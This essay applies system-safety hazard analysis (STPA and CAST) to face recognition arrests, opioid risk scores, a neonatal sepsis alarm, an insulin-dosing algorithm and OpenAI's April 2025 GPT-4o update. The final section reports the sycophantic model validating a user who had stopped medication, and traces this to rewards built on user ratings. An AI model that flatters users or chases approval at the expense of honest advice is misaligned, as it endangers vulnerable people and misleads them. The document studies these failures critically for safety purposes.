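The rate of false leads depends on the model and its database, and testers could measure it in an afternoon if they had suitable photographs. Analyzing the organization leads to this better test of the model and also shows why the test matters. A detective who knows that four leads in ten are false has a reason to look for other evidence.

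### What went wrong in real arrests

By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years had been linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The count includes only known cases, so it leaves out people who plead guilty or never learn that a face match led to their arrest.

The best-documented recent case is from Florence, Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).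 The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what he did.

According to Osorio's complaint, the police department already had the right rule, since its policy allowed officers to use a match as a lead but not as an identification. In STPA's terms, the department provided a control action, and the controlled process did not follow it. An analyst would ask whether any supervisor saw how detectives were using their matches. The judge who signed the warrant also depended on the detective for information. The November ruling found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have followed if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The analysis by Jatho and colleagues contains the resulting hazard, a wrongful warrant, but not this unsafe control action:

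*The detective provides a warrant application that leaves out how the police identified the suspect, while a face match is the only evidence [hazard: a judge issues a warrant for an innocent person].*

One possible requirement is that the judge be told where the match came from and what independent evidence supports it. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

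Other cases also depend on what police did with a match. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Angela Lipps, who spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports on a Nevada case that depends on how the police department trained its officers. In Florida, a father was detained for a time and lost $45,000 after a face match in Jacksonville. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) attributes such arrests to faulty use of the technology and a lack of investigative rigour.

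These cases support the hazard list, which includes training deficiency, misplaced confidence and wrongful warrants. No test of the algorithm would have revealed whether a detective looked for a second piece of evidence. The cases also suggest that Jatho and colleagues analysed the less important side of their diagram, at least for preventing arrests like these. Better metrics from the developer might have made the detectives more careful, but a detective who disregards the department's own rule may also disregard an error rate.

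### A score with the wrong target

American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are databases of people's prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Many programmes also give doctors and pharmacists a risk score for each patient. Jatho and colleagues could confirm that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used a score based on machine learning, and that five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses required their pharmacists to consult one.

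The best-known product is NarxCare, whose scores run from 000 to 999. Its maker has not published the full formula. *Dosing Discrimination*, a legal critique, lists criminal history, sexual trauma, method of payment and distance travelled for treatment among the risk indicators. These are poor guides to a patient's intentions. As one report in the AI Incident Database points out, someone who travels far and sees several doctors may be looking for drugs, or may be chronically ill and unable to find care nearby.

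The analysts began with about 30 losses and grouped them into five: death, injury or disability; unequal benefits or harms; social or economic injury; worse healthcare; and patients pushed into crime or unsafe treatment. They then examined two of the seven control loops they had drawn and identified 13 unsafe control actions. Four concern the score a doctor receives, and nine concern the developers' decisions about the problem and the data. One of the four occurs when the system provides no score. The value then defaults to zero, so a doctor may mistake a patient the system has no information about for one with no risk.

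Jatho and colleagues' main finding is that the score's objective function, the quantity that a training algorithm maximizes or minimizes, does not match the states' goal. States adopted the scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but they report that the developers optimized the score to reduce diversion, which is the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Diversion is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the states' goal, and is useful only if less diversion means fewer deaths. A patient in severe pain who can no longer get a prescription may buy drugs on the street, where nobody controls the dose, which puts the patient in more danger even though the diversion figures improve.

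The paper's description of the target as diversion is less certain than it implies. NarxCare includes a separate Overdose Risk Score, which KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes as a way to help medical providers assess a patient's overdose risk. Jatho and colleagues cite state manuals that call key variables "predictive of unintentional overdose death", but they don't reconcile this with a target of diversion. Their criticism fits how some states and pharmacies use the scores better than it fits every score in the product.

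Even a score with the right target could mislead a doctor. The economist Angela Kilby, cited in the AI Incident Database report, notes that the algorithm predicts a person's lifetime risk of addiction, not whether another prescription would change it. The doctor needs to know the prescription's effect. A patient who is already addicted may have a very high score even if refusing the prescription would not help.

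### How scoring doctors can push patients out

In the hypothetical system, the monitoring programme also scores the doctors. It tracks how much opioid medication they prescribe and the average risk score of their patients. It also compares their prescribing with standards that don't account for how ill the patients are. Doctors who exceed a threshold receive a warning letter, and where state law requires it, the programme later reports them to law enforcement.

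Some invented numbers show the incentive. A doctor has 20 patients, of whom 19 score 200 and one, who is seriously ill and sees several specialists, scores 900. The average is:

(19 × 200 + 900) / 20 = 235

If the programme writes to every doctor with an average score above 220, this doctor will get a letter. Refusing to treat the one patient would lower the average to 200, but it would leave the patient who most needs a doctor without one and change nothing about the other 19.

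The programme would probably count this as a success. It receives data on prescriptions, so when the patient disappears from the doctor's records, the data show a safer doctor and less opioid medication. If the patient then turns to street drugs, the database does not record those purchases. The programme's process model is wrong because the feedback stops just as the danger increases.

Jatho and colleagues describe this pressure in their account of the control loops, and "abandonment" is one of their hazards. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The 2022 paper suggests a practical response: analysts should also examine each relationship in the opposite direction, asking how a doctor might change his or her behaviour to influence the programme. But the 13 published unsafe control actions include none for the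 warning letter. One would be:

*The monitoring programme provides a warning letter to a doctor whose average score is high because a patient is seriously ill [hazard: the doctor abandons the patient].*

To prevent this, the programme would need information about patients' medical needs before it warned a doctor, and some way to learn what became of patients whom doctors turned away. A more accurate risk score would not provide either. The analysts had not found out how anyone audits pharmacists, so their description of how the programme controls them ends in question marks.

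### The numbers behind a high-risk flag

To show how often the scores could mislead, Jatho and colleagues cite Kilby's tests of models that she built from similar data and features. Among the 1 per cent of patients with the highest scores, 11 per cent were true positives, meaning patients who needed the intervention. These made up 37 per cent of all such patients. The paper does not give the prevalence, the share of all patients who need the intervention, but it follows from the other figures:

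prevalence = (0.01 × 0.11) / 0.37 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

For 100,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Need the intervention | Do not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent by score | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 187 | 98,813 | 99,000 |
| Total | 297 | 99,703 | 100,000 |

Classifying the top 1 per cent as high-risk is correct for 98.9 per cent of patients. Classifying nobody as high-risk would be correct for 99.7 per cent but useless, so overall accuracy is a bad guide when the outcome is this rare. The scores do contain information, since a patient in the top group is 37 times as likely as the average patient to need help. Yet eight or nine out of ten people in that group do not need help, and most of the patients who do are outside it.

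Jatho and colleagues call such error rates prohibitive, but whether they are depends on how the doctor responds to a high score. If the doctor spends ten minutes asking about other medicines, 890 unnecessary conversations may be justified to reach 110 people in danger. If the doctor refuses treatment, 890 people needlessly lose their medicine, and the 110 may be worse off too. Kilby's percentages came from testing models, so estimating the harm also requires the doctor's response, which the control structure includes.

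Opioid risk scores from Epic, a seller of medical records software, have produced a similar figure. Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* describes a study of these scores for more than 700,000 patients. According to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, physicians should expect about one in ten flagged patients to have an adverse outcome, and the designers deliberately accepted many false positives. A peer-reviewed study did find that NarxCare's score could be a useful initial screener. The danger that Jatho and colleagues describe arises when such a score is used to settle an inquiry instead of starting one.

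Researchers can also simulate what happens as doctors' decisions change the data. *FairSense* (2025), a method for studying fairness over time, includes a model of opioid scoring in which doctors prescribe according to a threshold, which the researchers vary from 0.3 to 0.7. A patient's score affects the number of later hospital visits, which are added to the patient's record. The researchers have to choose the direction of this effect before they can quantify the feedback loop, and they assume that people with higher scores will probably need more visits. Jatho and colleagues worry about a different scenario, in which patients with high scores lose their doctor and so may disappear from the records.

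The scores remain in use. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment*, an ethnographic study published in September 2026, calls NarxCare widely adopted and examines how it affects clinicians' authority and accountability.

### Does the method find such problems "mechanically"?

Jatho and colleagues write that their analysis yields scenarios like the wrongful arrest "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection". If so, a competent team could find the same hazards in a system nobody had criticized yet. Their two cases can't show this, because critics had already examined both.

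The researchers acknowledge that others had already identified the mismatch between overdoses and diversion. They reply that they found it in the first steps of STPA, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research. But they had read that research, including Kilby's, and used it to reconstruct the system. They also knew about the pressure on doctors, since their initial list of losses includes a quote from an earlier review on how the threat of prosecution encourages doctors to abandon patients. They describe the failures that come from using an imperfect face recognition system on a large population as "well known".

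Their account of the work does not sound mechanical either. They report that a team can spend considerable time on competing levels of abstraction and struggle to choose the right controllers. They also write that the involvement of the sociologist, who belonged only to the drug-score team, "paid dividends" in both analyses, so the work seems to depend more on who takes part than a mechanical procedure would.

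The question of timing shows how much depends on the analysts' judgement. In 2022 they found it useless to ask whether a development decision came too early or too late, and they replaced STPA's question about duration with one about quantity, such as too many or too few features. Yet their 2023 tables for face recognition contain two timing faults: defining the problem after building the model, and starting to screen data too late to keep out unethical or illegal material. Rismani, a co-author of the 2022 paper, also used the timing question in the text-to-image analysis to find the late filtering requirements. Analysts who had dropped the question after the drug-score analysis would have missed all of these.

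A more modest claim, which is easier to defend, is that STPA makes analysts write down what a system is for before they look at what its developers optimized, so they are less likely to overlook a mismatch between the two. It also lets anyone trace a requirement back through an unsafe control action to the loss the requirement should prevent. Researchers could test whether STPA works better than ordinary careful thought by giving the same manuals to several teams that had not read the critics and asking only some of them to use STPA.

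The paper has even weaker evidence that the mismatch has caused deaths. Jatho and colleagues note that drug diversion and opioid prescribing fell markedly as states adopted monitoring programmes, while the overall overdose death rate rose. This fits their theory, but illicit fentanyl spread during the same period and could have raised the death rate whatever doctors prescribed. In a 2022 footnote, they more cautiously called the harmful effect a possibility "at least not refuted" by the statistics. To establish a cause, researchers would have to compare similar patients just above and below a threshold that doctors act on, or states that introduced the scores at different times, and count overdoses among the people who lost their prescriptions.

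## A sepsis alarm and an insulin pump: adapting the method to different kinds of AI

Both of Jatho's teams included an STPA expert, but PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) is a guideline for practitioners with no training in system safety. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon first posted it in 2024 and revised it in 2026. They wanted to know whether STPA needs changing for AI, since people may not understand how a model works, what it can do or what it will produce. Besides the text-to-image product, they analysed two medical systems that differ from it in these respects: an alarm for sepsis in premature babies and an algorithm that sets insulin doses. They concluded that the four steps apply to all three, with some adaptations.

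For the sepsis alarm, the lead author talked to two people who had helped build it and otherwise relied mainly on a published paper about the model. For the insulin system, the lead author met regularly from February to August 2023 with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom was developing the dosing algorithm and had worked extensively with physicians. The authors do not mention consulting any patients, parents or nurses on either case.

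### A warning that doctors do not yet see

Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that premature babies can develop after their first days of life. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it late. A baby may die if doctors wait for certainty, but treating every suspected case means giving some babies antibiotics they don't need, with the risk of side effects.

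Researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht built a model to warn doctors earlier. According to *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (2023), they used records of infants born at 32 weeks or earlier and matched 292 who had sepsis with 1,497 who did not. The model works from heart rate and blood oxygen, which the hospital's monitors record every minute. Rismani and colleagues describe it as linear regression, but the Utrecht researchers report logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

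*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ...

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each *x* is a measurement, such as how much the heart rate varies, and each *w* is a weight the model learned. Anyone with the weights can see how much each measurement contributed to a warning. Medical experts considered these contributions clinically relevant.

When doctors first suspected sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.73. This means that, given one random infant with sepsis and one without, it would score the infant with sepsis higher 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a simulation on past records, it detected at least 47 per cent of sepsis cases before doctors had, with no more than three alarms a day. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the system, the hospital was running it in "shadow mode", meaning it made predictions but doctors did not use them.

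### What changes at each step

The guideline divides losses into three kinds. Safety-critical losses are deaths and injuries, performance-related losses include wasted time and damaged reputations, and sociotechnical losses include loss of privacy and autonomy. STPA already allows all of these, so the guideline mainly changes where analysts look for them. Rismani and colleagues direct analysts to taxonomies of algorithmic harm, regulations and the communities affected. The guideline's examples of performance-related losses include venture capital and public trust, and analysts who list both a start-up's loss of funding and an infant's death will have to rank the two themselves.

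Even a wider list of losses can omit the problem a project is meant to address. The insulin researchers want to personalize doses because clinical trials often exclude people with several illnesses and people from minority groups, so the standard doses suit them less well. Yet the four losses for this case, which are life or health, quality of life, efficiency and money, do not include unequal benefit. An algorithm that worked well for the usual trial participants and badly for everyone else would appear in the analysis only as a number of wrong doses.

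The authors draw three system boundaries for each case. For the sepsis alarm, these enclose data collection and processing, model development and evaluation, and clinical use. They are wary of drawing a boundary around the model alone, because developers choose its data and design but do not directly control, and sometimes don't understand, what it learns.

Some of the hazards listed inside these boundaries are causes. For the sepsis alarm, the physician misunderstanding the model's output is listed as a hazard. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, this is a faulty process model, which belongs in the fourth step. The hazard would be that an infant with sepsis goes untreated. This matters because an analyst who starts from the physician's misunderstanding has already decided where to look for the fault.

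In the control structure, the same component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, and the sepsis alarm shows why. For the third step, the guideline groups unsafe control actions into three families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | The insulin pump does not release the dose that the patient needs |
| Poor design or misuse | The data team selects measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis |
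| Communication or coordination | Developers receive the wrong safety requirements, or receive them too late to act before launch |

These families sort actions by the source of the problem, whereas STPA's four ways sort them by what is wrong with the action. Using the families therefore starts some of the fourth step early, but it also gives analysts a quick check on their coverage. All 17 unsafe control actions identified in the operation of the insulin system are functional, which suggests either that the other families do not matter there or that the diagram left out the people who would make them relevant.

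The loss scenarios in the fourth step include technical faults, users with false beliefs about the system, and missing feedback between teams. For example, the developers of the sepsis model might settle its design before a clinician tells them what would be useful at the bedside.

### When advice becomes an order

Rismani and colleagues draw two diagrams of the same sepsis alarm software in clinical use. In one, physicians are allowed to ignore the alarm. The physician is at the top, sends two control actions (ordering a blood culture, and diagnosing and prescribing) and receives the alarm as feedback. In the other, the hospital requires physicians to use the system, so the alarm is above the physician and has its own control action.

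The difference changes what the analyst has to ask about a false alarm. If the alarm is optional, a false one is faulty feedback, and the analyst asks why a doctor might believe it. If doctors must respond, the false alarm is itself an unsafe control action:

*The alarm system provides an instruction to test for sepsis while the infant's heart rate has changed for another reason [hazard: an infant without sepsis undergoes unnecessary tests or treatment].*

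The diagram for the mandatory alarm also needs to include the hospital's management as a controller, because software has no authority over a doctor until somebody grants it, and here that would be management. Without management in the diagram, people investigating a bad instruction could stop at the software and never ask who made the alarm mandatory or what information would lead them to withdraw that rule.

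A hospital in Rotterdam has tried something between the two. *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial monitor that calculates every hour how much an infant's risk of sepsis has risen. Until January 2018 the staff could not see the score. Under a guideline introduced that month, clinicians can consider a blood test for signs of inflammation when the score rises more than two points above the infant's baseline. If the test is positive, they take a blood culture and start antibiotics. The score is therefore advisory, but once a doctor has ordered the test, the guideline largely determines what follows. An infant who clearly looks septic gets antibiotics at once, whatever the score.

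The blood test matters because most rises in the score are misleading. Kurul and colleagues cite a study of 2,384 patients in which more than 90 per cent of rises had nothing to do with sepsis, so starting antibiotics after every rise would usually mean giving them for the wrong reason. After the guideline came in, sepsis episodes were less severe, and neither antibiotic use nor the number of blood cultures rose significantly. Deaths within ten days fell from 10.3 to 7.6 per cent of episodes, a difference that could be due to chance. The drawback was more blood tests, a median of three per infant instead of one, in babies who typically weighed about 1.2 kilograms at birth. The hospital compared two periods without a control group and introduced a new sepsis drug during the second, so the guideline may not explain all of the improvement.

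Doctors can also come to treat an alarm as mandatory when no rule requires it. The losses in the sepsis case include damage to the physician's reputation. If colleagues criticize a doctor who overrode a correct alarm but not one who followed a false alarm, doctors will learn to comply, much as the warning letters in the opioid case could teach doctors to avoid certain patients. An analyst should therefore find out how often doctors override the system and what happens to them when they do.

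### Tracing a late diagnosis

One benefit the authors claim for PHASE is that it connects a harm to the people who can prevent it. Suppose a hospital uses the optional alarm, and a doctor diagnoses sepsis in an infant a day late. The cause might lie in the data, in the model or in how the doctor read the alarm, and each would leave different evidence:

| Origin | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
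|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The training data lacked infants like this one, or a measurement that would have revealed the illness | With the missing data added, the same type of model detects other infants like this one |
| Model deficiency | The data contained the pattern, but this type of model could not represent it | A different type of model, trained on the same data, detects them |
| Misread alarm | The alarm sounded, and the doctor took it for a false one | The alarm log, the times of the doctor's orders and the doctor's own account |

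Investigators should start with the log, because it shows whether the alarm sounded. If it sounded in time, they can examine what the doctor saw and believed. Otherwise, they have to experiment with the model. They need to test it on a group of similar infants whose data wasn't used in training, because retraining changes many scores at once and the new model might flag a single infant by chance.

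Body temperature is a plausible data gap. According to *Developing innovative methods for measuring body temperature in preterm infants*, a Utrecht thesis, models make little use of it because the incubator's temperature distorts the reading. The choice of control data also matters. In *Improving machine learning models of late onset sepsis prediction* (2025), a model trained with separate infants as controls reached an AUC of 70.9 per cent. Adding control data from the infants with sepsis themselves raised it to 86.2 per cent. The test group contained only 12 infants with sepsis, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, investigators who saw only the first model's poor score could easily have blamed the algorithm rather than the control data.

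A model deficiency could arise if a drop in heart rate variability were dangerous only when blood oxygen also dipped. A logistic regression adds up the two signs separately, so it cannot represent this unless the developers give it a combined measurement. A method based on decision trees can learn such a combination from the separate measurements. The Utrecht researchers tried three types of model, including a tree-based one, so they could make this comparison.

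Some late diagnoses fit none of the three. Suppose a model with invented weights computes *z* = −4 + 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂, and both measurements equal 1 for a particular infant. Then *z* = −1.5 and *p* is about 0.18. If the developers set the alarm to sound at 0.20, it stays silent. The data may be good and the model as accurate as anyone could make it, but somebody chose the threshold to spare the staff false alarms. The person to ask about the late diagnosis is whoever decided how many alarms the staff could tolerate. Detecting at least 47 per cent of cases early leaves up to 53 per cent without an early warning, even when everything works as intended.

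The origins can also combine. A doctor who has answered nine false alarms may dismiss the tenth, which is real. The log would show a misread alarm, but retraining the doctor would do little to prevent false alarms. A second check, like Rotterdam's blood test, might prevent more of them.

Shadow mode cannot supply evidence about misreading, because no doctor reads the alarms. The Utrecht simulation in effect counts a timely alarm as a detection, whether or not anyone would have acted on it. The diagram of clinical use also has a gap here, because Rismani and colleagues left out nurses and parents to keep it simple. A nurse may be the first to hear an alarm and decide whether to call the doctor.

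### An insulin dose without a doctor in between

The insulin system acts directly on the patient. An artificial pancreas consists of a sensor that measures glucose, a pump that delivers insulin and a program that calculates how much to give. The Canadian researchers want the program to learn each patient's needs by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The project was still at the research stage when the authors analysed it.

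The boundary around the insulin pump system in operation is easy to draw. The system has a single purpose, to deliver the right dose at the right time, and only a few components, which exchange known signals. Its output is an amount of insulin, so the two hazards are giving the patient too much or too little. No one interprets the system's decision before the insulin is injected. The diagram would look familiar to an engineer who had applied STPA to an airliner's automatic brake. The sepsis alarm, by contrast, can help or harm an infant only through what a doctor does, so its boundary has to include the doctor's beliefs and the hospital's rules.

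Even in a system this small, working parts can combine badly. Insulin takes time to act. Suppose a patient's glucose is 10 millimoles per litre, the target is 6, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 2. The right dose is (10 − 6) / 2, or two units. Fifteen minutes later the sensor correctly reports that glucose is still near 10. If the algorithm responds with two more units, the patient's glucose will end up at:

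10 − 4 × 2 = 2

That is dangerously low. The unsafe control action is:

*The dosing algorithm provides a second dose while the first has not yet taken effect [hazard: the patient receives more insulin than needed].*

A suitable requirement is that the algorithm receive a record of the insulin already in the patient's body. Tests in a simulator would reveal the fault only if the simulator included the delay. The developers train and test the algorithm in simulation, so a false assumption there could cause the fault and also hide it. Rismani and colleagues cover this in a separate analysis of the design stage, in which the developer is the controller and chooses the reward, the simulated patients and the time of evaluation. In one of their loss scenarios, the reward favours a quick drop in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

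The operational diagram contains a few mistakes that a beginner might copy. It lists monitoring the patient's glucose as a control action, although this is feedback by the guideline's own definition. It also labels the patient a controller, although according to the text the patient controls nothing. The patient can't send information directly to the pump or the algorithm, so someone who feels faint or is about to go for a run has to rely on the sensor. The analysis includes autonomy among the possible losses, but this part of it reports no social or ethical risks. Asking what happens when a patient wants to stop a dose but has no command to do so would have identified one.

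The boundary is less clear once the device is used at home. The third insulin analysis adds a physician, who may prescribe the device to an unsuitable patient, and a caregiver, who may misinterpret an alert.

### Retraining and wider use

The three kinds of AI also change in different ways. A logistic regression keeps its weights until someone retrains it. A reinforcement learning algorithm may go on adjusting while the patient wears the pump. A generative model can turn out to have abilities its developers did not expect, and these may amount to new control actions. In the PHASE diagram, a change in what the model has learned is a change in its process model, a change in its outputs is a change in its control actions, and a new way of testing it is a change in the developers' feedback.

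Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to update their work over time, especially when the control structure changes. But retraining a model doesn't change its box or arrows in the diagram, so an analyst who updates only when the diagram changes could miss the retraining.

The sepsis alarm shows how retraining might go wrong. The Utrecht researchers used positive blood cultures to decide which infants had sepsis. If doctors come to rely on the alarm, they may order fewer cultures when it is silent. An infant whom the alarm missed, and whom nobody tested, could then enter the next training set as healthy, and the new model would learn to miss similar infants with more confidence. Its test scores might even improve, since the test data, like the railway's, would contain the same false labels. To prevent this, the hospital could adopt a requirement:

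*Before the hospital retrains the model, the data team must receive an estimate of how many infants had sepsis that neither the alarm nor a blood culture detected.*

Using the alarm on a wider group of infants creates a similar problem, even if the software doesn't change. The model was trained on data from infants born at 32 weeks or earlier. If the hospital later put infants born at 35 weeks on the same monitors, the alarm would score them too, and nothing on the screen would show that the training data included no such infants.

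With the insulin pump, the change can come from the patient. Steroid drugs raise glucose, so an algorithm that kept learning during a course of steroids would learn to give larger doses. When the course ended, those doses would be too large until the algorithm readjusted. The physician would need to know how far the doses had drifted, and the algorithm would need input showing that the patient had stopped taking the drug.

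### Four claimed benefits

Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts find system-level hazards, consider social factors, trace harms to the people who can prevent them, and track new hazards over time. Their evidence is three cases, all analysed by the same lead author, and a trial of the guideline with students.

The cases partly support the first claim. They reveal hazards between people, such as developers choosing a design without hearing from clinicians. But the paper also claims that PHASE can detect hazards that accumulate from separate problems, and it presents nine separate diagrams without following any fault from one to the next. Tracing the late diagnosis described above requires all three sepsis diagrams together.

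It is also unclear how much of the sepsis analysis was new. One hazard it lists is that the training data contain measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on these could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion rather than the illness. The Utrecht researchers had already taken care to exclude such measurements, and had limited the number of alarms to avoid alarm fatigue, another listed hazard. The lead author used the Utrecht paper as the main source, so the method may have organized what the developers already knew.

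PHASE prompts analysts to consider social factors, but the missing loss in the insulin case shows that a prompt is not always enough. The claim about tracing harms is plausible because the diagrams show who controls what, but nobody has tested it on a real injury, since neither medical system was treating patients. The guideline also leaves out the writing of safety requirements, which is the step at which a trace becomes useful.

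Tracking hazards over time has the least support. The research ran from September 2022 to December 2023 and did not follow either medical system through a retraining or a change of use.

Four graduate students tested an early draft of the guideline, and the authors also taught it in a course on the ethics of intelligent systems and presented it at workshops. They write that the feedback helped them validate and improve it, but they do not report how long the students took, what they found or whether two of them analysing the same system drew similar diagrams. The last result would be useful because the authors acknowledge that an analysis depends on the views and values of whoever does it. They also warn that a poor analysis could give outsiders false assurance. This is more likely because the guideline is meant for people without safety training.

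## A release decision that went wrong: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rismani and colleagues had to fill gaps in their control structures with assumptions because companies rarely publish how their teams work together. OpenAI made a partial exception in spring 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. Its answers were geared toward winning users' approval at the expense of honest advice.

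The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day, and complaints followed at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a worse case, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of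 GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis of this episode. *M-CARE* (2026) presents it as a clinical case report and diagnoses a badly calibrated feedback loop in training, but it treats the model as the patient, not the company. The nearest CAST analysis, in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), examined an algorithm that chose patients for a care programme by predicting their insurance costs, a poor measure of need for groups who use too little care. It found that the administrators, engineers and doctors all lacked feedback about how the algorithm performed in use. OpenAI's decision-makers had plenty of feedback, so their case needs a different explanation. This section's account of controllers and feedback is an interpretation of OpenAI's posts and the Times interviews, not an investigator's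 finding.

### From candidate to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which had received five major updates since May 2024. Developers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The training includes reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers by combining several reward signals. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

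OpenAI then put the finished candidate through several checks. Offline evaluations scored it on stored questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

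According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidates, and scores for intelligence and safety reduced these to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

With the people who approved the release at the top, the control structure has these links:

| Decision-makers' link to | What they sent | What came back | How they weighed it |
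|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | A request for a more intuitive, effective personality | A candidate made of changes that had each looked beneficial | It went on to the full review |
| Evaluators | The candidate, for scoring | Good results, with no measure of sycophancy | In favour of release |
| Expert testers | The candidate, to try out | Remarks that its behaviour "felt" slightly off | Too subjective to outweigh the numbers |
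| Users in the A/B test | The candidate, in place of the current model | Favourable ratings and more return visits | Decisive |
| All users | The update, without advance notice | Complaints within two days | Enough to reverse the release |

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but OpenAI has not disclosed who had the final say at the top of the control structure. Georgetown Law lists this among its open questions. The expert testers gave feedback but had no authority to stop the release.

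Approving a release is a control action, and here it was unsafe in the second of STPA's four ways, because the controller provided it where it did harm:

*The decision-makers provide release approval while the updated model readily endorses false or dangerous beliefs [hazard: ChatGPT reinforces a vulnerable user's delusions or plans].*

The loss scenario has to explain why they did so. OpenAI's account and the Times interviews support three explanations, each with a different remedy.

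### A test that was not part of the release process

OpenAI acknowledges that none of its release evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI did not need to invent one.

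So a model-level evaluation would probably have caught the sycophancy, which counts against any claim that only an analysis of the organization could have found it. But a test protects users only if its result can change the release decision. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. It might have treated a sycophancy test the same way and released the update despite a bad result.

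A hazard analysis could have connected the rule in the Model Spec to a test and a threshold. In June 2025, Mylius wrote in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that none of the companies building the most advanced models described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. They may have had one internally.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, which weakens the defence that the need for a test was clear only in hindsight. That defence is usually stronger, because a chatbot has countless possible flaws and no company can test for all of them.

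### A warning in words and a result in numbers

The decision-makers also had a warning. OpenAI writes that it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because the users who tried the model liked it. It calls this the wrong call. This is strong evidence that someone received a warning and overruled it, because the admission goes against the company's own interest.

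Accounts differ on what the warning contained. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

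Both versions could be true, if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves and nobody entered it as a result of the tests. The difference matters for the remedy. If the decision-makers heard only that the model felt off, the warning lost its content on the way up, and OpenAI needed a better channel:

*Before approving a release, the decision-makers must receive each tester's objection in writing, with examples of the answers that caused it.*

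If they did hear the word "sycophancy", a better channel would not have helped. OpenAI would instead have needed someone who had the authority to refuse the release and was not also responsible for ChatGPT's growth. Leveson and Thomas's imaginary company adopted a similar rule when it stopped letting project managers judge milestones.

Hindsight may distort this explanation more than the others, because people who had doubts remember them better after a failure. We can also infer little from the testers' unease without a record of how often they felt it, which OpenAI has not published. The decision-makers had some reason to discount the remark if the testers had found every earlier update slightly off and those updates had caused no trouble, but very little reason if this was the first time.

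It is also unknown whether the testers were short of time. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, but the report was not about this update.

### Ratings as both reward and evidence

OpenAI believes that the training changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

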